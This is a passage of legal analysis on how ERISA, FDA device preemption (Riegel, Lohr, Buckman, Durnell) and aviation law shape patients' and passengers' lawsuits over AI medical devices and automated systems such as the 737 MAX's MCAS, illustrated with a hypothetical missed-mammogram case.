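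In *Healthcare Ally Management of California, LLC v. WSP USA, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit let the surgery centre's successor sue for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone relied. It could sue because ERISA does not regulate the relationship between an outside surgery centre and a plan administrator, and because the claim depended only on whether Aetna's actions had matched its statements, not on whether it had applied the plan correctly. A related claim that Aetna had to keep its promise failed, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Reverses ERISA Preemption Ruling As To 1 Claim* (2026).

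The same company had lost a similar case against United Healthcare eight months earlier, when a Ninth Circuit panel (2025) upheld the dismissal of both types of claim. That decision was unpublished, but the August ruling is binding precedent. As with the other early rulings, nobody has yet proved what Aetna said on the phone.

The decision does little for patients. The court stressed that the patient could not have brought this claim under ERISA and had received her treatment. If an insurer's automated phone line wrongly told a hospital that Keller had 30 days of cover, the hospital might now be able to sue in California. But if it told Keller the same thing, the insurer would argue that her loss was a denied benefit and that ERISA was her only remedy.

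### The case for ERISA's bargain

Federal law does not require every employer to offer health benefits. Large employers face a tax penalty if they do not, but they can still choose how generous to be. When Congress passed ERISA in 1974, it worried that heavy regulation would discourage employers from offering plans at all. The law gave workers enforceable rights to what their plans promise. In return, employers got one set of rules in every state and protection from unpredictable verdicts. A company with staff in 40 states can run a single plan and use the money it saves on lawsuits for wages or benefits. The insurer in *Cannon* made the uniformity argument, defending preemption as part of a "uniform regulatory regime".

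Some of this applies well to software. A national employer would struggle if each state set different rules for the same claims program. If juries could award millions over a single denial, plans might approve treatment of little value and pass the cost on to everyone. For a patient disputing a $100 test, a quick appeal and a free independent review are more useful than a right to sue for damages.

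The argument is weaker for injuries. Congress could allow damages under a single federal rule, so uniformity does not require limited remedies. Insurers also sell individual policies in states that allow damages for bad faith, though employers might respond differently to the same liability because they can reduce or drop their plans. Courts applying section 502(a) enforce the balance they believe Congress struck, without trying to measure the effect on costs.

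In 1974, a plan usually received the bill after treatment, so a wrongful refusal left the patient with a debt that paying the benefit would clear. Plans now often decide whether to cover treatment before the patient receives it. In *Corcoran v. United HealthCare* (1992), an administrator refused to approve a hospital stay for a woman with a high-risk pregnancy and authorised part-time nursing at home instead. The baby died while no nurse was on duty. The Fifth Circuit held that ERISA barred the parents' claim, acknowledged that this left them with no remedy for what may have been a serious mistake, and suggested that Congress might want to reconsider the law.

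Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Breyer, made a similar appeal to Congress in *Davila* but agreed that the Court's precedents decided the case. Congress debated a right to sue health plans around 2001 but did not enact one. The same limits on damages apply whether a nurse or a program denies the care.

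## Riegel v. Medtronic and AI medical devices

When a patient sues the maker of medical software over an injury, her chances depend mostly on how the software reached the market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, reviews a few devices in depth and gives most others a lighter review because they resemble an existing product. The Supreme Court has held that the in-depth review blocks most state-law claims against the manufacturer, while the lighter review leaves most of them open. About 96% of the entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices went through the lighter review, so federal law protects most makers of medical AI far less than it protects an employer's health plan.

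### The preemption clause and the routes to market

Before 1976, states largely supervised new medical devices as they saw fit. That year Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, partly in response to infections and deaths caused by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The preemption clause, 21 U.S.C. 360k(a), forbids states from imposing a requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for that device. The clause applies only to state requirements that relate to safety, effectiveness or another matter that the federal requirement covers. A state duty that matches the federal one can therefore survive, but it could not under the Medicare Advantage clause.

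The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most new devices in the highest class, such as replacement heart valves, are supposed to go through premarket approval. The manufacturer submits the design, production methods, proposed label and safety evidence, and the FDA must find a "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness.

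To get 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the original act, a manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, called the predicate. Congress had let devices from before 1976 stay on sale without approval, and it created this exception so that their makers would not have a monopoly. The exception became the normal route to market. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) and granted premarket approval to 32.

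De Novo classification, available since 1997, is for a new type of device that poses a low or moderate risk and has no predicate. The FDA decides whether general rules, usually with "special controls" such as testing and labelling requirements, can make the device type reasonably safe and effective. Other manufacturers can then use the first device as a predicate in their own 510(k) applications.

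The depth of FDA review differs greatly by pathway. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court used figures given to Congress in 1987 to put the average review at 1,200 hours for premarket approval and 20 hours for a 510(k) application. For AI devices up to June 2024, *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* found median review times of 134 days for 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for premarket approval. The gap in days is much narrower than the old gap in hours, but the days can include weeks when nobody is working on the application, and only four of the devices counted had premarket approval.

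### Lohr and the devices that only had to be equivalent

Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker. It failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead through 510(k) in 1982. Lohr sued under Florida law for negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Medtronic argued that section 360k barred the whole case.

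The Supreme Court let Lohr's claims proceed. It held that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety", so the FDA had never required the lead to have any particular design. If the older device was dangerous, an equivalent one could be just as dangerous. The FDA had warned Medtronic by letter that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device". The Court also found the FDA's manufacturing and labelling rules too general to displace her claims on those subjects, because they applied to devices of every kind.

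This reasoning applies with some force to AI. Muehlematter and colleagues traced the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that many chains led back to devices without any AI. The FDA may rely on useful test data when it finds a neural network equivalent to such a device, but the legal question is still whether the two are equivalent. Manufacturers can fairly criticize the 20-hour figure because reviewers now ask for much more evidence than they did in 1982, but the added evidence does not by itself turn a clearance into a requirement to keep a particular design.

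Clearance may not help much as a compliance defence either. In *Cisson v. C. R. Bard* (2016), a case about surgical mesh, the Fourth Circuit upheld a trial judge's decision to keep evidence of 510(k) compliance from the jury. The judge had reasoned that compliance showed little about safety and that the evidence could mislead jurors into thinking the government had approved the product.

### Riegel and the devices the FDA approved

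Charles Riegel had a heart attack in 1996, and his doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen a blocked artery. The balloon burst, and Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the label advised against using the catheter in arteries like his and gave a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres, but the doctor inflated the balloon to ten. Riegel might therefore have struggled to prove that Medtronic caused the injury, but the courts ruled that his main claims were preempted before deciding that question.

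The catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* had premarket approval. The Supreme Court (2008) held, eight to one, that section 360k barred common-law claims challenging the safety or effectiveness of a device sold in the form the FDA had approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labelling among the claims that approval preempts, to the extent that they add to or differ from federal requirements.

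Justice Scalia's majority opinion applied the statute in two steps. It first asked whether the FDA had imposed requirements on this particular catheter, and found that it had, because Medtronic had to make the device with almost no deviation from the specifications that the agency had found reasonably safe. It then asked whether New York's tort duties were also "requirements". Riegel's lawyers argued that a general duty of care is not a requirement "with respect to" a device, since it covers other products too. The Court rejected this argument because New York was applying the duty to the catheter.

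As a practical reason for its ruling, the majority also noted that the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks. The agency once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived. A jury, Scalia wrote, "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", because the patients the device helped are not in court.

Suppose a program that reads mammograms finds 54 of the 60 cancers among 10,000 women and wrongly flags 700 healthy women. With a lower alarm threshold, it would find 57 and wrongly flag 1,100. If the FDA approves the higher threshold, one of the three women whose cancers only the lower threshold would have caught could ask a jury to find that choice unreasonable. None of the 400 women spared a false alarm would testify, but the manufacturer would be in court with experts and every reason to explain the trade-off. Juries already hear such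 evidence about 510(k) devices, so the majority's argument is weaker than it first appears.

Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, focused on why Congress wrote the clause. California had begun requiring its own approval for some devices, and she concluded that Congress meant to stop state programmes like this from competing with the FDA, not to end injury suits. The act gave patients no federal claim for damages, and she found it hard to believe that Congress, responding to injuries caused by the Dalkon Shield, would silently take away patients' existing state claims.

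She also compared devices with drugs. The FDA's review of a new drug is at least as rigorous, yet patients had sued drugmakers for decades and no one in Congress had treated the lawsuits as a threat to the agency. Under her reading, a manufacturer could still have offered FDA approval as evidence of due care, or shown an actual conflict with federal law. Scalia answered that Congress had written a preemption clause for devices but not for drugs.

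Justice Stevens agreed with much of Ginsburg's history but voted with the majority on the result. He thought Congress had used words that reached further than its members had imagined, and that the Court had to follow those words. His position is perhaps the most persuasive of the three. The history gives little support to the majority's policy argument, but it is difficult to read "any requirement" as excluding legal duties that judges enforce.

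### Parallel claims and the limit in Buckman

A manufacturer with premarket approval can still be sued if it broke the FDA's rules. *Lohr* and *Riegel* both allow parallel claims, which enforce a state duty that matches the federal one. If the FDA approved a catheter that withstands eight atmospheres and the company shipped one that burst at six, an injured patient could sue for negligent manufacture. She would also have to prove carelessness and harm, but under *Lohr* these extra requirements narrow the state duty rather than add to the federal one. The Riegels kept a claim of this kind but lost it before trial.

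The Supreme Court's decision in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) sets a limit. The FDA had twice refused to clear a manufacturer's bone screws for spinal surgery. With help from a consulting company, Buckman, the manufacturer then split the device into parts and applied again, this time stating that they were intended for the long bones of the arms and legs. The FDA cleared the parts. Surgeons used the screws in spines anyway, as doctors may legally do, and patients later sued Buckman for deceiving the agency.

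The Court held that federal law impliedly preempted these claims. The FDA can investigate fraud, seek penalties and seize products, and it needs discretion in using those powers. If state juries could also punish applicants for poor disclosures to the agency, applicants might submit far more paperwork than the FDA needs or give up on useful devices. The Court also relied on 21 U.S.C. 337(a), under which the federal government enforces the device laws, so a patient cannot sue to enforce them.

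A claim over an approved device must therefore meet two conditions. The company's conduct must have broken a federal requirement, or *Riegel* bars the claim, and the patient must be enforcing a duty that state law already imposed, or *Buckman* bars it. In litigation over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis heart leads, the Eighth Circuit called the gap between the two rules narrow.

Courts disagree about some claims in that gap. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the Ninth Circuit let a patient sue under Arizona law because the company had allegedly failed to make such reports. The Eleventh Circuit rejected a similar theory in *Mink v. Smith & Nephew* (2017), holding that manufacturers owed the reporting duty to the FDA. In 2018, the Arizona Supreme Court held that state law contained no such duty, which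 removed the basis for *Stengel* in Arizona.

The reporting question could matter more for AI than for a catheter. A hospital notices when a catheter's balloon bursts, but a program that misses one tumour in ten leaves no obvious sign of failure in any single case. The manufacturer may be the only one able to see the pattern, because it receives complaints from many hospitals. If it does not report the pattern, a patient in a state that follows *Mink* may have no claim based on that failure to report.

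A patient also needs to know what the FDA approved before she can allege a departure from it. The agency publishes a summary of each approval but keeps much of the file confidential. Some courts allow for this lack of access at the start of a case. In *Bausch v. Stryker* (2010), the Seventh Circuit let a patient proceed without naming the precise specification the company had violated, since she could not yet have seen it. Other courts demand more detail, and there a complaint about a confidential algorithm could fail before anyone discloses how the algorithm was meant to perform.

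### What Durnell adds

*Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, the June 2026 decision on Roundup's missing cancer warning, strengthens the liability shield for approved devices. The pesticide statute's preemption clause is nearly identical to section 360k, and the Supreme Court called *Riegel* "dispositive". It reasoned that if the FDA's approval of a device creates binding requirements, so does the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of a pesticide label.

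The decision also rejected Durnell's pesticide version of an argument that *Riegel* had left open for medical devices. Federal law bans the sale of "misbranded" devices, including those without adequate warnings, just as it bans misbranded pesticides. A patient could have argued that her state's duty to warn matched this general ban and was therefore parallel. The *Durnell* majority acknowledged that *Riegel* had not considered such an argument. According to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Backs Monsanto in Fight Against Roundup Warning Claims*, a law firm's analysis, the ruling makes it harder to present warning claims as parallel when a regulator has approved the label without the warning.

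Justice Ginsburg noted in *Riegel* that the Court had not decided how the preemption clause applies to dangers that emerge after approval. Durnell raised the same concern about pesticides, and the majority answered by pointing to the agency's continuing oversight. A device manufacturer can now make a similar argument, because the FDA must withdraw approval if it finds a device unsafe under the conditions on its label. But the concern remains serious for AI, because a tool's accuracy can fall when a hospital buys a different scanner, and the FDA may not learn of it for a long time.

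*Durnell* helps devices with 510(k) clearance much less. The majority distinguished an earlier pesticide case, *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which farmers sued over claims about how well a product worked. Those suits survived because the agency had not reviewed effectiveness when it approved the label. By the same logic, a clearance based on equivalence should not block a lawsuit over safety. Dechert, another law firm, expects the ruling to affect over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, whose statutes have similar preemption clauses.

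### How many AI devices the law shields

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, which, according to FDA's *CDRH New* page, it updated on 4 September 2026. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, sorted all 1,614 entries by route:

| Route | Entries | Share | State claims against the manufacturer |
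|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96.2% | *Lohr* leaves most open |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% | Neither *Lohr* nor *Riegel* decides |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% | *Riegel* bars most |

So only about one entry in 77 clearly has *Riegel*'s protection. That share is not unusual, since premarket approvals made up about 1% of the FDA's decisions on the two main routes in 2005. The share of AI entries that came through De Novo or premarket approval has fallen from 26% before 2016 to about 3% since 2023, as new products have had more predicates to rely on.

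The FDA's list counts authorisations, so a company with five cleared versions of one program appears five times. Alshahrani merged the repeats into 1,195 devices and found that 510(k) still accounted for 95%. The FDA does not claim that the list is complete. The list also does not record how many patients each device serves, and one approved product in wide use could matter more than 50 cleared ones that hospitals never bought.

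Patients cannot rely on the FDA to make up for a barred lawsuit. The agency can order a manufacturer to repair, replace or refund a device, but according to the *Lohr* opinion, it seldom did so, and a refund would not compensate anyone for an injury. Among 903 AI devices, Windecker and colleagues, whose work Alshahrani summarises, found recalls for 43 and clinical performance studies for only 56%. Babic and colleagues found that many of the 943 reports they examined of problems with AI devices lacked the details needed to tell whether the AI was at fault.

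### De Novo devices and automated insulin pumps

A De Novo device falls between the two Supreme Court cases. The manufacturer can argue for preemption because the FDA has no predicate to compare the device with, so the agency must weigh the device's own risks and benefits and decide whether the special controls will make it reasonably safe and effective. *Riegel* relied on this difference between reviewing a device's own safety and comparing it with a predicate when it called premarket approval "federal safety review". The special controls are also legally binding.

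The patient can argue that special controls rarely dictate a specific design. They might require the manufacturer of an image-reading program to test it on representative patients and publish the results, but let the manufacturer choose the algorithm and alarm threshold. The manufacturer can also change the program without a new 510(k) clearance unless the change is significant. *Riegel* depended on the FDA's requirement that a device keep its approved form, and De Novo has no equivalent requirement.

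The best approach is probably to compare each claim with each special control. The Ninth Circuit did something similar in *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), in which a woman sued after developing toxic shock syndrome from using tampons. Tampons did not have premarket approval, but an FDA regulation specified the warning they had to carry. The court held that this specific rule preempted her claim for a stronger warning. Under that approach, a special control that prescribes particular words would block a claim that the label should have used different ones, but a control that calls only for adequate testing would not block most design claims.

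The answer could affect many more than 40 devices, because the special controls also bind later products of the same type. Alshahrani counted 181 clearances that reused a classification created by a De Novo grant. One 2018 grant, for software that alerts doctors to a suspected stroke, led to 85 of them. If courts gave special controls the same force as premarket approval, the shielded share of the list could rise from 1.3% to about 15%.

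Automated insulin pumps show how arbitrary the difference can be. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which adjusts a patient's insulin using readings from a glucose sensor, received premarket approval in 2016. Tandem's Control-IQ software does much the same job, but the FDA authorised it through the De Novo pathway in 2019. If the same design error caused each product to give a patient too much insulin, *Riegel* would probably bar the suit against Medtronic, while the suit against Tandem would have a good chance of continuing.

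Faults outside the dosing algorithm can also be dangerous. In 2024 Tandem had to correct a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery and could stop insulin delivery. The FDA reported 224 injuries. An ordinary programming fault like this may be easier to prove than a bad prediction, because an engineer can reproduce the crash.

A software fault can lead to a large award when preemption does not bar the claim. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences Corp.* (2009), a heart monitor's faulty software caused a catheter to overheat during surgery and burn the patient's heart. The jury heard that the company had known of the fault for years, and awarded punitive damages as well as compensation. A Washington appeals court upheld the verdict. Singh's lawyers did not have to explain how a neural network behaved, but the case shows what a patient can recover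 when a court treats defective software like any other dangerous part of a device.

### A mammogram program that misses a cancer

Suppose Ruth Keller has a routine mammogram. A program that marks suspicious areas for the radiologist marks nothing on her scan, and the radiologist reports it as normal. Eighteen months later she learns that she has breast cancer and that a small tumour was visible on the first scan. She also discovers that the manufacturer trained the program on few images of dense breast tissue like hers, and that the label does not mention this.

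Keller could make three complaints about the manufacturer: that it designed the program badly, that it failed to warn radiologists, and that it supplied a version that did not meet the specification the FDA had authorised. The route to market affects each one differently:

| Route | Poor design | Missing warning | Departure from specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Barred | Barred | Open as a parallel claim |
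| 510(k) clearance | Open | Open | Open |
| De Novo | Probably open | Depends on the special controls | Open |
| Outside device regulation | Open | Open | No FDA specification |

If the program had premarket approval, the FDA would have reviewed its design, test results and label. A jury verdict that the manufacturer should have used more images of dense tissue or put a warning on the label would add to the FDA's requirements. Keller's best hope would be to show that the hospital received something other than the approved product, perhaps because an update had silently lowered the program's sensitivity.

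The first radiology device on the FDA's list is a program for detecting breast cancer on mammograms, which came to market in 1998 through premarket approval. In January 2020 the FDA moved this type of software to the middle risk class, which opened it to 510(k) clearance. A manufacturer that chooses clearance can now bring such a program to market faster but, because of *Lohr*, gives up most of the protection from lawsuits that premarket approval provides.

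If Keller's program has 510(k) clearance, she can pursue her design and warning claims and, if she wins, recover full damages under state law. The manufacturer might argue that the special controls that now apply to this software preempt those claims, but the controls leave many design choices open. If the program instead analysed breast MRI scans, it might belong to a device type that the FDA created through its De Novo process in 2017. Its manufacturer would make the same argument, which would be somewhat stronger if its own device was the one the FDA reviewed in that process.

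Keller still has to prove that the program made a difference. The manufacturer will say that the radiologist should have seen the tumour without help. Whatever regulatory route the program took to market, Section 360k does not usually stop Keller from suing the radiologist or the hospital for malpractice, because those claims concern how doctors practised medicine. But if *Riegel* protects the manufacturer, the doctor may be solely liable for a mistake that the program contributed to.

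### Software outside device regulation

The FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain software from the legal definition of a device. Decision-support software qualifies for this exclusion only if it advises a health professional, lets her independently check the basis for its recommendation so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software, and does not analyse medical images. A program that reads Keller's mammogram is therefore still a device, even if it clearly shows the basis for its results.

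A different program could qualify. Suppose software combines the radiologist's written report of Keller's dense tissue with her age and family history to advise whether she needs an MRI scan. It cites the medical guideline it used and wrongly advises against the scan. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, giving one recommendation instead of a list of options could make such software a device. The agency revised its guidance in January 2026 to say it did not intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

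If the program is not a device, section 360k does not apply. If it is a device but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules, the section still applies only where there is a specific federal requirement, and the agency has not imposed one. Either way, Keller's state claims can go forward. The manufacturer might argue that Congress wanted such software to be unregulated and that a lawsuit would frustrate this aim. The Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*, holding that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards did not prevent a state from imposing liability for leaving them off.

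The program with the least federal oversight is thus among the most exposed to state law, which seems sensible because a lawsuit may be the only outside check on it. Keller would still have difficulty, because the program is exempt from regulation only if a doctor can review its recommendation for herself, and the maker will argue in its defence that she should have done so. A bill to protect AI used by professionals would strengthen that defence.

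### Algorithms that change after approval

Unlike a catheter, an algorithm can change after it is sold, and its manufacturer may want to retrain it every few months. Applying to the FDA each time would be slow, so in 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how it will control the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. The agency issued final guidance on plans for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization* notes that manufacturers can use a plan on any of the three main routes to FDA authorisation.

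*Riegel* protects a device sold in the form the FDA approved, but the FDA does not review an updated version before patients encounter it. A manufacturer would argue that the approved form includes the plan for updating the device. It would say that the FDA reviewed the kinds of change, the tests and the passing scores in that plan, so a jury that demanded a different test would be adding to the FDA's requirements.

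Suppose Keller's mammogram program has premarket approval and a plan that lets the manufacturer retrain it each year if the new version finds at least 88% of the cancers in a fixed set of test scans. The third version finds 90% overall but does worse than the second on dense tissue, which the plan does not require the manufacturer to test separately. If Keller argues that the manufacturer should have tested dense tissue separately, she is criticising a test protocol that the FDA approved, so *Riegel* probably bars the claim.

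Suppose that the plan did require a separate test on dense tissue, and the manufacturer skipped it. Keller could argue that skipping the test was negligent under state law and broke the terms of the approval. The plan makes this parallel claim easier to state because it replaces a vague duty to test properly with a written procedure and a number. *Buckman* should not bar the claim as long as she sues over the careless release of a bad version rather than over what the manufacturer told the FDA.

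The case is difficult if the plan left a choice open. For example, it may have let the manufacturer select the new training images, and the manufacturer may have bought a cheap collection with few images of dense tissue. Keller would argue that the FDA made no decision about those images, so there is no federal requirement for her claim to add to. She could cite the emphasis in *Durnell* on the agency's specific finding about cancer warnings, and the point in *Riegel* that an approved device may deviate very little from its specifications.

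The manufacturer could cite a footnote in *Durnell* in reply. Monsanto's opponents had argued that the company could have added a cancer warning without the agency's permission. The majority disagreed, but added that even if Monsanto had been free to do so, a state rule requiring the warning would still have added to federal law, which did not require it. A court that applied this reasoning to change plans could bar Keller's claim even though the manufacturer was free to choose better images. However, the majority did not need the footnote to reach its result, and the agency in that case had repeatedly studied the subject at issue. The comparison is weak if the FDA never considered how the manufacturer would choose the images.

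For a program with 510(k) clearance, a change plan should not by itself create *Riegel*'s protection, because the FDA still reviews the program for equivalence. The manufacturer could argue that the plan's passing scores are specific requirements for its device, much as the warning in *Papike* was. If a court agreed, claims that the scores should have been stricter might fail while other design claims continued.

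Alshahrani found only two entries on the FDA's list of AI devices whose names mentioned such a plan, though others may have one. The rules for generative AI are even less developed. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper in which it asked how it should evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Until the agency sets requirements for particular devices, manufacturers have little basis for invoking section 360k against a claim about generative AI in a cleared device.

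Keller would also have to find out which version of the program analyzed her scan. If the hospital's records show only the program's name, she may not be able to tell whether the manufacturer followed its plan. A claim that depends on the difference between the second and third versions could then fail because no record shows when the third replaced the second.

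## The Boeing 737 MAX and federal aviation standards

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner before an airline can fly it, much as the FDA must approve a new heart valve. Congress passed a clause displacing state-law claims about medical devices, but it never passed one for approved aircraft designs. Manufacturers therefore have to argue that federal aviation law displaces such claims by implication, and courts disagree about whether it does. Litigation over the Boeing 737 MAX might have settled some of that disagreement, after an automatic flight-control function contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. But Boeing accepted liability for the second crash, so no court decided whether the FAA's approval would have protected it.

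### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the plane handle like its predecessors. Airlines wanted this because their pilots could then switch to the MAX with little extra training.

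A small vane on the side of the nose measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. When the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the vane's reading was above a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column, but it started again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

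MCAS used a threshold and a response that engineers had fixed in advance, not machine learning. The plane had a vane on each side, but MCAS relied on only one during each flight, so one false reading could set it off.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement vane and that nobody had noticed the error. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. According to investigators cited by Fortune (2026), the system repeatedly forced the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor, and neither crew could regain control.

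The program worked as its engineers had written it. A lawyer could explain the alleged defect to a jury by saying that Boeing let one unreliable part control the tail.

### How the FAA certified it

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, which the FAA issues after finding that a design works properly and meets the agency's safety standards. An application for a new wide-body airliner might include 300,000 drawings, 2,000 engineering reports and 1,600 hours of flight tests. The MAX needed a narrower review because Boeing applied to amend the certificate for the original 737, which dated from the 1960s.

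The FAA does not have enough staff to check everything itself, so federal law lets it delegate the work to qualified private people. Many of these delegates work for the manufacturer and apply the FAA's rules on the agency's behalf. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that delegates did about 90% of certification work. One argument for delegation is that the engineers who designed a system often understand it best, but they also work for a company that wants the approval quickly.

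The FAA delegated much of the MAX's review to Boeing, including work on the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far in each activation. Some of the FAA officials responsible for the plane did not learn of the change.

Federal prosecutors alleged in 2021 that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled FAA officials about this change. Those officials decided how much training pilots needed. The FAA left MCAS out of its report on training, and airlines' manuals did not explain it to pilots. The FAA had therefore certified the MAX without fully understanding what MCAS could do.

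### Federal standards and state remedies

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 requires the FAA to set "minimum standards" for the design of aircraft. It has no preemption clause for safety, although Congress later added one for airlines' prices, routes and services. Its saving clause, 49 U.S.C. 40120(c), makes the statute's remedies "in addition to any other remedies provided by law". This clause preserves some lawsuits but does not specify whether a jury should apply the state's standard of conduct or the FAA's.

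In *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, held that federal law sets the standard of care for air safety while state or territorial law provides the remedy. Several passengers had been seriously injured in turbulence. The crew had switched on the seatbelt sign, as federal rules required, but had not warned anyone aloud. A jury found the airline liable under Virgin Islands negligence law, but the trial judge ordered a new trial, and the Third Circuit agreed with the judge.

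This arrangement gives an airline only limited protection, because the FAA also has a general rule, 14 C.F.R. 91.13(a), which forbids anyone to operate an aircraft "in a careless or reckless manner". A passenger can argue that a crew followed every specific rule and was still careless, and can recover full damages if the jury agrees.

### Sikkelee and the Cessna carburetor

In July 2005 David Sikkelee died when a Cessna 172 crashed shortly after takeoff in North Carolina. His wife, Jill, sued the engine's manufacturer, Lycoming, a division of Avco. She alleged that vibration had loosened the bolts joining the two halves of the carburetor, so that fuel leaked and the engine lost power. The FAA had approved the engine in 1966 with washers to lock these bolts. She argued that Lycoming should have secured them with safety wire, which the FAA had previously required.

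Lycoming knew that the bolts could loosen. By 1972 the FAA had forwarded 45 reports of the problem and asked the company to propose a solution. Lycoming told mechanics to check the bolts and retighten them if necessary, but it did not change the design.

The trial judge thought that *Abdullah* required a federal standard of care, and the only one he could find for engine design was the type certificate. He therefore concluded that Lycoming had met the standard by obtaining the certificate. Avco's *Appendix* (2019) to its Supreme Court petition reproduces the two Third Circuit opinions that followed. In the first, *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), the court held that federal law does not occupy the field of aircraft design and that *Abdullah* applies only to operations in flight.

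The court gave three reasons for treating design differently. The FAA's flight rules govern how crews behave, whereas its design rules govern how manufacturers obtain a certificate. The design rules are also a collection of technical specifications, some very detailed and others requiring little more than that a part work properly. And the FAA has a general rule against careless flying but none against careless design. A jury could therefore apply Pennsylvania's standard of care unless it conflicted with a specific federal requirement.

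Lycoming had relied on *Riegel*, which shields medical devices with premarket approval. The court accepted that the two reviews were similarly rigorous, but *Riegel* had depended on the preemption clause in the medical device statute.

In 2018 the Third Circuit considered whether Jill Sikkelee's claim conflicted with the type certificate. Lycoming could not lawfully change the approved design without the FAA's permission, so it compared itself to a generic drugmaker, which cannot strengthen a warning label on its own. The majority thought Lycoming was more like a brand-name drugmaker, because it had written its own design and often changed it with the FAA's approval, whereas a generic drugmaker has to copy another company's product. To establish a conflict, Lycoming needed "clear evidence" that the FAA would have rejected the change, but it had none, and the FAA had asked it to solve the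 problem.

Judge Roth dissented because an aircraft manufacturer, unlike a brand-name drugmaker, must wait for approval before making a change. She read the Supreme Court's drug cases as protecting any company that needs permission in advance, however likely the agency is to grant it.

Her reading fits the wording of those cases better than the majority's does. But it creates a bad incentive, because a manufacturer that learned of a danger could avoid liability for the old design by never asking the FAA to approve a new one. The majority objected to this result and noted that Congress had described the FAA's standards as minimums.

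The law firm Jones Day (2018), which agreed with the dissent, called the ruling narrow and advised manufacturers to keep raising conflict preemption. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2019) agreed with the manufacturers that federal standards alone govern aircraft design, because an aircraft that flies between states should not have to satisfy a different design rule in each. Yet it advised the Supreme Court not to take the case, partly because no other appeals court had directly disagreed and Lycoming could still develop its conflict defence. According to SCOTUSblog's *Avco Corp. v. Sikkelee* docket, the Court declined to hear it on 13 January 2020.

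That agreement among the appeals courts ended in 2023, when the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held in *Jones v. Goodrich* that federal law does occupy the field of aircraft design. The same alleged defect can therefore lead to a trial under state standards in Philadelphia but not in New York.

### The 18-year limit for small aircraft

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 (GARA) bars most lawsuits filed against a manufacturer more than 18 years after it delivered the aircraft. If the claim concerns a newer part, the 18 years run from when that part was installed. Many small planes stay in use for decades, and Congress wanted to relieve their manufacturers of what courts have called a "long tail of liability".

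GARA covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that were not carrying passengers on a scheduled service at the time of the accident. The Cessna qualified, but a 737 on an airline flight does not. The limit also does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly misled the FAA about something that caused the harm or withheld required information about it.

Suppose Ruth Keller's brother owns a four-seat plane delivered in 2005, and in 2026 its original autopilot software puts the plane into a fatal dive. GARA would bar a suit against the manufacturer, even if the software had always been defective. If a mechanic had replaced the autopilot in 2015, the family could sue over the new one until 2033, subject to state deadlines. A software update would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether new code on old hardware counts as a new part.

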